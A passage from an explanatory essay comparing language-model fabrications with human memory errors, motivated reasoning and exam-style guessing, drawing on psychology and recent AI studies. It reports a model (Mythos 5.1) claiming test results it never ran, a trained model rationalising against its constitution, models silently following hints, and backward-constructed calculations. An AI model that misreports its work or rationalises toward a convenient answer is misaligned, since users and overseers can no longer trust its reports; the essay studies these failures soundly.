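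The rule supports the memory comparison less than it first appears to. It uses the facts that appear once to estimate the facts that never appear, which a model can get right only by luck. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can come close to the lower limit, so in principle a model could retain every birthday it saw once and err only on the rest. A person who gives a stranger's birthday without ever having learned it is guessing rather than misremembering.

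The comparison works better if models also lose facts that were in their training data, and the evidence suggests that they do. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more documents in their training data were relevant to the question. Accuracy kept rising well beyond one relevant document, so one exposure was often not enough. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely make mistakes about country capitals or Einstein's birthday, which appear many times in training data. They also report that a 2026 follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between fabrication, the singleton rate and calibration. These findings fit the prediction that memory errors should be more common where information is scarce.

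When models lack a fact, their answers also look like reconstruction. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials didn't match. Each answer is the sort of thing an abbreviation usually stands for, much as a cake is the sort of thing people usually have at a party.

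### Trying the word lists on models

If models misremember as people do, they should also accept the missing words. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models 12 lists and then asked about 168 words one at a time. The three largest models accepted at most 1.1% of the missing words, compared with about 70% for people in an earlier study that used the same lists. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, showed a weak version of the human pattern, accepting 20% of the missing words and none of the unrelated ones. Qwen2 7B was just bad at the task, accepting about a third of both.

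In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of missing words and 5.3% of other words that weren't on the lists. They describe this as similar to the human effect, but the gap of about six percentage points is much smaller than the 82-point gap in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment. Two smaller models that Cao and colleagues tested rejected every missing word.

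The most humanlike result comes from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 54 models that anyone can download. On average, the models accepted 45% of the related words that weren't on the lists, compared with 77% for people. But many of the models did poorly on the task overall. Among the 21 that accepted listed words reliably more often than unlisted ones, the false acceptance rate was about 40 percentage points higher for related words than for unrelated ones, compared with 46 points higher for people. The estimate for models is imprecise, and it conflicts with the near-perfect scores of de Langis and colleagues' larger models. The two studies used different models and prompts, and de Langis and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could change which of two models did better.

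These experiments may all test the wrong kind of memory. The list is usually still in the text the model is working from, so the model can look it up. People who could see the list would also make few mistakes. A model that answers a question about a birthday without searching the web has no such text and must rely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Success on a visible list is therefore weak evidence about fabricated facts.

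Systems that can't look up exact words do make the human error of recognizing related words that weren't on a list. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports a test of an embedding model, a program that represents each word as a point so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers counted a word as "remembered" if its point lay close enough to those of the words on a list. They set the cutoff so that no unrelated word passed, but 58% of the related words missing from the list still did. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports the same figure for a database built on such points, and no false recognitions by language models that could read the list.

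Both papers compare the 58% with a human rate of about 55%. That human rate is close to Roediger and McDermott's figure for false recall, in which people produce the word themselves. But the embedding test is more like recognition, and the false recognition rates for Roediger and McDermott's students were between 72% and 84%. The near match between 58% and 55% is therefore partly a coincidence. That doesn't affect the finding that the errors arise from closeness in meaning alone, with no motive in the system.

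*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of memory inside a single model. Hybrid models combine attention, which can look up exact words earlier in the text, with a recurrent state, a running summary of limited size. The researchers made the models answer using only one or the other. They asked whether the exact word "sleep" had appeared in a list that included "bed", "rest" and "pillow". The models correctly answered no when using attention alone, but often answered yes when using only the summary, although they rarely accepted unrelated words. With only the summary, they also wrongly answered yes for "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight".

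The summary kept the general meaning of the list but lost the exact words, much as Bartlett thought people do when they remember a story. A model's weights are also much smaller than the text they compress, so they may lose exact details in a similar way. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because the summary covered a short prompt rather than years of published text.

### Mixed-up pairs and misplaced digits

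Models also confuse which details belong together, even with the text available. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists of made-up objects and their locations, then asked about real pairs and about new pairs that recombined the same items. The model wrongly accepted 17% of the recombined pairs when each item appeared in one pair, and 53% when each appeared in 20. It still recognised at least 97% of the real pairs. People also find it harder to judge facts about something with many associations, which psychologists call the fan effect. A model that attaches a real scientist's name to a colleague's paper may be making the same kind of mistake.

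Other errors look less human. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared how models and people recall strings of digits. Under one method for making the models' recall more humanlike, 87% of their wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. The models often reproduced a whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people seldom do. Models and people can therefore have similar overall error rates but forget in different ways.

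A better test would ask people and models about knowledge they acquired long ago. Matic Šardi and Grega Repovš (2025) propose one in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*, using ambiguous cues that should provoke false answers from both. The paper is a thesis plan and has no results yet.

### Do fabrications read like stories?

Bartlett's readers changed the folktale into one that made more sense to them. In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that fabrication in models reflects a similar impulse to turn scattered information into a coherent narrative, as people do when they lack details. To look for this tendency, they trained a program on Reddit posts to score, from 0 to 1, how much a text resembles a story, and applied it to three existing collections of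 true and false replies.

False replies scored higher in all three collections, but the two largest gaps came from collections that included human replies, so they are weak evidence about models. In one, people had written the replies, and the averages were 0.62 for false replies and 0.52 for true ones. The other, with a gap of similar size, mixed human replies with ones from older models. In the third collection, ChatGPT had written the false replies, and the averages were 0.655 and 0.638. Its creators had also told ChatGPT to write something false, so the replies may not represent fabrications that arise on their own. Sui and colleagues found that more storylike replies were also more coherent, but this relationship explained almost none of the variation in coherence. The study is interesting as an early attempt to treat fabrication as reconstruction, but its evidence for a narrative impulse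 in models is weak.

### Agents that believe their own notes

Some models work as agents, taking many actions to complete a task. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied an agent design called Reflexion, in which the agent writes a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads it on the next attempt. They examined old logs of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the early years of ChatGPT, doing chores in a text-based simulation of a house.

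The agent had written at least one note in 50 of the tasks. In 16 of those, at least half of the later notes were near copies of earlier ones, and the agent did not name the object the task was about in any of the 121 notes. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation restated the task at the start of every attempt.

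Dixit and colleagues compare this to a failure of reality monitoring, because the agent treated something it had made up as something it had observed. Motivated reasoning is a poor fit, since a tomato seems no more convenient than a mug. But the agent's storage worked, since it wrote a false note and later read back exactly what it had written. The closest human parallel is someone who writes the wrong appointment in a diary and then trusts the diary over the reminder letter.

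The false notes did some harm, though perhaps not much. When the researchers erased the notes before each attempt, the agent completed two of the 16 tasks on the first try. Those two had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. It failed the other 14 with or without notes, so those tasks may have been too hard. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes but also completed only two tasks.

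The notes improved when the researchers wrote a program that copied the task description and the failed actions from the log into the prompt for each new note. The share of notes that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the agent completed three of the 16 tasks. Outside evidence like this should help correct a memory error, but it might also help a weak model that had misunderstood its task.

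### Objections to the comparison

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stress that a model has no record of a lived event. Dean had sat in a room with Nixon, and Roediger and McDermott's students had heard a list of words. A model that gives the wrong birthday never had an experience to misremember. A student's report of reliving a word that nobody spoke has no clear equivalent in a model that answers "yes".

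This is a good objection to comparing models with people who misremember events, but people also remember facts without remembering how they learned them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but couldn't say when they learned it. Kopelman's patient C got a fact of this kind wrong when he said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. A model's wrong birthdays and book titles can still resemble errors in memory for facts.

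The objection is harder to answer when a model reports its own actions. Mythos 5.1's note that version 2 of a game opponent "wins decisively" looks like the mistake of someone who imagined locking a door and remembers locking it. But that person has only a faint memory to rely on. If the model also made a source-monitoring error, it did so with an exact record of its actions available.

Invented references are a problem for the single-appearance rule. Authors, journals and universities all publicise academic work, so most references should appear many times in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network represents such information less reliably than a database of titles would. That explanation has little to do with how rare a fact is, but it fits the memory comparison quite well. A researcher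 with 20 papers and 50 co-authors presents much the same difficulty as an object with 20 locations, and a model could easily combine a real name with the wrong title.

The theorem also covers mistakes that aren't memory errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering two or three when there is one. Models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the answer right. A model that is bad at telling true from false will make errors whatever the cause, so the theorem can't by itself show that the cause resembles human forgetting.

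The most serious limitation is that the theorem explains errors after pretraining, while people mostly use post-trained models. Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, but the model then matches its training text less closely. Kalai and colleagues think fabrication persists mainly because exam-style grading rewards guessing.

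Missing knowledge also can't explain why gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer SimpleQA questions while o4-mini almost never did, though it can explain why both models lacked so many answers.

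## The case for motivated reasoning

Missing knowledge may explain some of a model's errors, but models also make false statements when they have the information they need. Mythos 5.1, for example, reported a decisive win in tests that its own record showed it had never run. People do something similar when they want one answer more than another. To show that a model engages in motivated reasoning, researchers need evidence that something other than the truth favoured a conclusion and shifted the model's reasoning toward it. Psychologists spent decades trying to show the same thing in people, and their disputes are a good guide to what experiments on models can show.

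### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) defined a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. A doctor reading a stranger's scan mostly has an accuracy goal, and a patient hoping for good news has a directional one. Kunda argued that both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of thumb people use. People with an accuracy goal choose the ones that seem most appropriate, and people with a directional goal choose the ones most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

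Psychologists usually create an accuracy goal by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive. In experiments by Kruglanski and Freund, people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify their judgments worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took the evidence in. But more careful thought doesn't always help. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

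To study directional goals, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to believe that extraversion is an advantage and others that introversion is. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times they had been introverted. But the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whatever the researchers had told them.

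Kunda concluded that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. The process feels objective to them because they don't notice they have used only part of what they know.

Motivated reasoning and memory error can overlap. Ross and colleagues persuaded some people that brushing their teeth was bad for their health. These people then reported having brushed less often than people who had heard that it was good for them. A wish to have behaved sensibly may have distorted their memories. Or they may have had no such wish and used their new opinion of brushing to work out how often they must have brushed.

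### Reasons for choices

People sometimes give a good reason for a choice that had a different cause. They may be defending the choice, but the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people also do this when they have nothing to defend.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for items on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

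Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking seems like a reason to prefer it, unlike its position on the table. If this is right, someone who only hears about the situation should give much the same explanation as someone who was in it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to judge a job applicant from a file. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then rated how much each detail had influenced them, while other people who hadn't seen the file guessed how much each would. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 for the four judgments. The women accurately reported what had influenced their view of the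 applicant's intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between their reports and the real effects, but the outsiders did just as well. The women's reports of what had influenced how much they liked the applicant were inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.31.

Models give explanations of this kind too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer while another works out the last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, the model describes adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The model's explanation is what an outsider would have guessed, and nothing suggests that the model gains by giving it.

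Nisbett and Wilson's studies have weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, which would make those denials motivated. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper could accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing why the comparison favoured the pair on the right, and the explanation would then be incomplete rather than false. But the stockings were identical, so a shopper who praised the finer knit of one pair was also wrong about the stockings.

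The stocking study also can't identify which individuals gave a false reason, because it only shows a pattern across a group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify them in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps when they happened, and no more than 26% when later reports were included. Their reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

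The researchers called this "choice blindness". In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they later presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but nobody was building on. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen between, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

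Recent evidence suggests that many people notice the swaps in choice-blindness experiments and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and, after the researchers explained the trick, correctly picked out 83% of the rest. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the study, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures.

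The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, which was closer to the original study. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, although their pupils still widened. The original experimenters also used sleight of hand, which may fool people more thoroughly than a computer does. So in choice blindness studies, some people probably miss the swap, while others notice it but go along with it. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason in order to be cooperative is neither misremembering nor reasoning toward a conclusion they want to believe.

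### The cold objection

Psychologists call an explanation "hot" if it involves wishes or feelings and "cold" if it involves only beliefs and the processing of information. Suppose a student who usually gets good marks fails an exam and decides it was unfair. The student may be protecting their pride. But their past marks also give them some reason to suspect the exam, so they could have reached the same conclusion from what they already believed. In the 1970s, critics argued that all the research that seemed to show motivated reasoning could be explained in this cold way. Some theorists concluded that no experiment could decide between the two kinds of explanation.

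Kunda thought that some experiments had settled the dispute between hot and cold explanations. In a study by Festinger and Carlsmith, people who described a boring task as fun afterwards rated it more favourably than they otherwise would have. The hot explanation is that saying something they didn't believe made them uncomfortable, and they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem's cold explanation is that people infer their own opinions from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. But Zanna and Cooper found that people changed their opinions only when they had nothing else, such as a pill, to blame for feeling tense. This counts against Bem's explanation, because an onlooker's inference shouldn't depend on how people explain their own tension.

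The experiment also illustrates Kunda's limit. After calling the task "a lot of fun" and "exciting", people rated it only 1.35 on average, on a scale that went up to 5. In another study, people who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it.

Researchers have no accepted equivalent of a tense feeling to manipulate in a model, so they have to find the motive another way. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two analysts who read the same reports of election irregularities. One has a strong prior belief and updates it fairly, while the other searches for evidence that supports a favoured result. Both can reach the same conclusion, so the paper defines motivated reasoning by how an agent searches for and weighs evidence, not by what it concludes. However, its definition is broader than Kunda's because it covers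 any bias in favour of what the agent already believes, and people can cling to a belief they would be happy to find false.

### A trained preference and a contrary instruction

Researchers can study a preference in a model by first training the model to have it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta, to favour one kind of answer. They then gave it a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that required the opposite.

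The researchers tested five settings. In one, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, but the constitution told it to consider the risks and avoid harm. In two others, the model chose between a guaranteed, middling outcome and a gamble. They trained one copy of the model to prefer the guaranteed outcome and then told it to take risks, and did the reverse with another copy. The last two settings used the same approach with a choice between a reward now and a larger one later.

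The model wrote 16 responses to each training question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring ones as good examples and the lowest-scoring ones as bad examples. They repeated this ten times, with 230 to 238 questions per setting. The scores put no direct pressure on the model to argue in any particular way, and the constitution did not appear during training. The researchers then tested the model on about 60 new questions per setting.

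As training went on, the model obeyed the constitution less in every setting. It also increasingly argued that the constitution required the choice it had been trained to make. In one case, the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward. It played down the relevant principle by reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it reasoned that writing a racist essay would make people angry and so help combat racism.

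To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), based on signs such as vague statements and jumps in logic. The average score rose steadily during training. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples on the same scale. The human and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one gave a 1 and the other a 5.

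That is good agreement for such a subjective judgment, but all 50 examples came from one round of training in one setting. It is also unclear what the score measures. Genuine reasoning declined at about the same rate as obedience to the constitution, so a judge that only detected disobedience might have produced a similar curve. One way to test this would be to include answers in which the model openly says that it is ignoring the constitution. Those answers would be disobedient without being motivated, so a good judge should give them low scores.

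The wording of the prompt probably made the effect larger. In the four settings without harmful requests, Howe and Carroll prompted the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first answer. When they instead told it to follow the constitution rigorously, it complied more often. Compliance still usually fell with training, but less smoothly. This fits Kunda's limit, since a stricter instruction leaves less room for a convenient interpretation. But clearer instructions also tend to work better for reasons unrelated to motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so it's hard to know how much the results would vary.

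The study's best feature is that it trained preferences in opposite directions. One copy of Llama argued for safety when told to take risks, and another argued for risks when told to be safe. Since they started out as the same model, the difference in training must explain why they argued for opposite choices. If every copy had drifted toward safe choices, we could suppose that Llama had always considered them wiser.

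Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from reasoning text that misreports how the model reached its answer. A football supporter can truthfully describe a biased assessment of a foul. A model's chain of thought could likewise accurately record slanted reasoning, or it could be a balanced argument that had nothing to do with the answer. They tested whether the argument was slanted, but not whether it produced the answer.

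### Hints that change the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside models for the influence of a suggested answer. They tested three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (many academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint toward that option, so most of the hints were wrong.

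The researchers used three types of hint. For the "sycophancy" hint, they told the model that an expert had indicated a particular answer. For the "metadata" hint, they put the answer inside a formatting tag labelled as the correct choice. For the "consistency" hint, they inserted an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already given the answer, and then asked it to explain its reasoning. This last setup closely resembles a choice-blindness experiment, because the model has to explain a choice it may never have made.

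Suppose a model answers A without a hint. When a hint says B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call the response "motivated" if the model switches to B and "resistant" if it sticks with A. When the hint says A and the model answers A, they call the response "aligned". Models seldom switched to an option that the hint hadn't suggested. If the hint had merely unsettled their answers, as extra text in a prompt can, the switches would have been scattered across the options.

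Consistency hints produced the most switches and metadata hints the fewest. Models resisted most often on algebra and switched more on common-sense questions. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, switched the most.

The researchers then trained probes to predict a switch from the model's internal activity. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded responses whose chain of thought mentioned the hint. The probes could partly predict a switch before the model had written any reasoning, with AUCs between 65% and 82%. An AUC of 65% means that, given one case where the model will switch and one where it won't, the probe scores the first higher 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

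This suggests that the reasoning text often comes too late to decide the answer, as it would if the model were justifying a conclusion it had already reached. But the scores are well below 100%, so the activity before the reasoning doesn't determine the answer in every case. A probe might also succeed by detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, since an unsure model is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't establish which features the probes rely on or whether those features cause the switch.

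Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the best probes were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, almost at chance in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end. They take this to mean that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer, even if it never mentions the hint. However, probes could also recover the hint at the end of Qwen's and Gemma's reasoning when the model had rejected it, so recovering the hint is not enough to show that it influenced the answer.

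### Working backwards from an answer

Anthropic traced the steps of a calculation in more detail, using a method that follows how concepts inside a model affect one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the step it described, finding the square root of 64. It could not calculate the cosine of a large number, and when the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce intermediate steps that would lead to it.

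Suppose a user asks a model to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and says that the answer is 4. If the model works backwards, it divides 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then writes that the cosine is 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gives 4. Because the written solution reverses the order of the computation, it looks like an independent check of the user's answer, but the model has not checked that answer.

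Anthropic calls this a form of motivated reasoning. Its evidence is more direct than a judge's score or a probe, because it shows how the suggested answer produced a particular false step. But the evidence comes from a small number of short prompts, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce distortions.

The same research shows that a model can work backwards without anything we would call a motive. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the last word of the second line before starting that line. In one poem, it planned to end on "rabbit" and wrote the line to get there. When the researchers suppressed the idea of a rabbit, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. We wouldn't call it motivated reasoning when a poet chooses the rhyme first. The backwards calculation may use a similar ability to write toward a chosen endpoint,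 and it misleads readers because they expect a calculation to run forwards.

### Reading the results cold

An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that switches to the expert's answer may be doing the sensible thing. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance of being right, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. An expert who is right 70% of the time says B. Suppose also that when the expert is wrong, each of the three wrong options is equally likely, so the expert has a 10% chance of saying B if the answer is really A, C or D. Bayes' rule multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance that the expert would say B if that option were right:

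- A: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04
- B: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21
- C: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02
- D: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

These add up to 0.28, of which B accounts for 0.21, so B now has a 75% chance of being right. The model should switch from A to B, and Mirtaheri and Belkin would label the switch "motivated". If the model had started with 95% on A and only 2% on B, the same hint would have raised B to only about 13%, and the model should have kept its answer. We would therefore expect fewer switches on questions models can solve on their own. The resistance on algebra questions fits that, although Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report the models' confidence.

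The differences between types of hint are harder to explain this way. Consistency hints produced the most switches and metadata hints the fewest, the reverse of what we would expect if models were weighing evidence. A metadata tag that labels an option as correct looks like stronger evidence than an expert's opinion, and a model's own earlier answer looks like the weakest of the three. A motive to appear consistent would explain the results. So would cooperation, because the consistency prompt asks the model to explain an answer it seems to have given. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants likewise gave reasons for choosing pictures they knew they had rejected.

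A model can also trust a hint too much without preferring the answer it suggests. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to assess sycophancy using Bayes' rule, cites earlier findings that models generally struggle with Bayesian reasoning. In one study, their beliefs departed from the rule more than people's did. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes mixed results, with models able to update properly after many coin flips but doing worse in more realistic conversations. Showing that a model gave a hint too much weight is therefore not enough to establish a motive, because the model may just be bad at weighing evidence.

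A better sign of slanted reasoning would be a predictable change of belief. A perfect Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, which means their expected future value equals their present value. If such a reasoner is 60% sure of A before thinking a question through, its confidence may rise or fall, but the average over many similar questions should stay at 60%. If a reasoner's confidence in its initial answer nearly always rises, its thinking is entrenching that answer. This test can be run without knowing the right answers. It would detect one-sided reasoning, but not whether a wish or a habit caused it.

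An experiment could also make the hint worthless as evidence. The prompt might say that a die roll had chosen the suggested option and that no expert had seen the question. A model that was only weighing evidence would ignore the suggestion. If the model being tested still switched to that option, and argued for it from chemistry or common sense, we could rule out sensible trust in experts as the reason.

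The model's failure to mention the hint seems to be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than its switch to the hinted answer, since a person who trusted an expert could simply say so. But the omission can also be explained without a motive, in a way close to Nisbett and Wilson's account. Worked solutions in textbooks justify an answer with facts about the subject and almost never mention that someone suggested it. A model that learned to explain answers from such text would leave out the hint for the same reason that Claude describes carrying the one. The comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers is imperfect, because the hint is in the model's prompt, whereas the shoppers had no reason to suspect that position mattered.

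Howe and Carroll's result is harder to explain coldly, as a change in the model's beliefs that makes safe options seem better to it. That change would explain why the model recommends the safe option, but not why it claims that an instruction to take risks supports that choice. Someone who sincerely preferred safety could say that the instruction was wrong. The model's misreading of the constitution also consistently favoured the trained answer, in both directions, which a difference in beliefs about risk doesn't explain.

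Even so, the result doesn't show that the model had a wish or preference, which Kunda's definition requires. Something other than the truth steered the model's reasoning, but two trained habits could have produced the same text. One is a habit of giving a particular answer, and the other, from earlier training, is a habit of writing explanations that agree with the answer and mention the principles in the prompt.

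The backwards calculation is also still partial evidence for motivated reasoning. Trusting the user could justify accepting 4 as the answer, but not claiming to have calculated the cosine. The suggested answer determined the false step, so we can trace the error's direction. As with the trained preference, it remains uncertain whether anything in the model corresponds to wanting to agree.

### From justifications to invented facts

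Most of this evidence concerns how models defend answers, not how they come to invent facts. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models chose from a list of options, and Howe and Carroll's model mostly chose between two. These models produced bad arguments for answers that someone else had supplied. DeepSeek-V3 offered no argument for any of the birthdays it gave for Kalai, so even if it had a bias toward answering, that bias didn't involve the selective use of evidence that Kunda described.

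The cosine example shows how motivated reasoning can produce a factual error. The value 0.8 is wrong, and the model produced it because its argument needed a number there. Other invented details may arise the same way whenever a model has committed to a claim and then has to support it. LLaMA-2, for instance, cited a nonexistent paper in support of a description of detritivores it had just given.

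But a model might invent a paper just as readily for a claim it had rejected, because it is good at producing plausible titles. To find out, a researcher could have a model take a position on a disputed question and then ask it for three papers supporting each side. If it invents papers equally often for both sides, the fabrication looks like faulty reconstruction. If it invents more for its own side, even when the real literature is equally large on both, it is biased towards its earlier answer.

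False reports of completed work need a similar test. If Mythos 5.1 confused a test it had imagined with one it had run, we might expect models to report imaginary failures as well as imaginary successes. A strong tendency to report success would suggest that something favours the convenient result, but memory error could also produce it, because a programmer who imagines running new code usually imagines it working. An experimenter would therefore have to change which result is convenient, for example by asking one copy of the model to show that a program works and another to show that it is broken, without letting either run it. A false memory of a typical test should be much the same in both cases, so if the first copy reported that the program passed and the second that it crashed, the assignment would have determined the invented result.

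## The case for neither: guessing for marks and indifference to truth

People who misremember usually believe what they say, and so do people whose wishes have biased their reasoning. But people also make things up without believing them and without quite lying. A student who doesn't know an answer may write one down anyway, and a salesman may describe a product without caring whether the description is accurate. Some researchers think models' fabrications are closer to these cases.

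### The student in the exam

Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student facing a hard question. Students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, often giving more detail than they know, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Outside school, people learn to admit uncertainty, partly because it soon becomes embarrassing to make up facts like someone's birthday. On this account, models are always taking a test, because developers judge them mainly by exams.

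Suppose a model has an answer that is 30% likely to be right, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Answering scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores nothing, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, answering scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points on average, and the model should decline.

The same sum works for any penalty. If p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the number of points a wrong answer costs, answering beats declining when:

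p − (1 − p)L > 0

Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if p is greater than a threshold t:

t = L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer give thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for "I don't know". At a threshold of 75%, declining would earn three-quarters of a point, so a guess would raise the expected score only if it had a better than 75% chance of being right.

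When wrong answers lose no marks, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected mark than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every test that marks answers as right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining. The list of possible answers is finite, and at least one is correct. The test-taker can't consistently believe that every answer has no chance of being right, so at least one has an expected mark above zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the test-taker works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails to settle the question.

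The penalty can also reverse a ranking of models. When Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison for *Nature*, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher when errors carry no penalty, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher when each error loses one point. With that penalty, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, both below the zero that a model would score by declining every question.

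### How benchmarks mark "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent benchmarks from four public leaderboards score abstention. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions; and SWE-bench, which scores models' software repairs by whether they pass a set of tests. On SWE-bench, answering "I can't find the bug" gets the same mark as submitting a repair that fails the tests.

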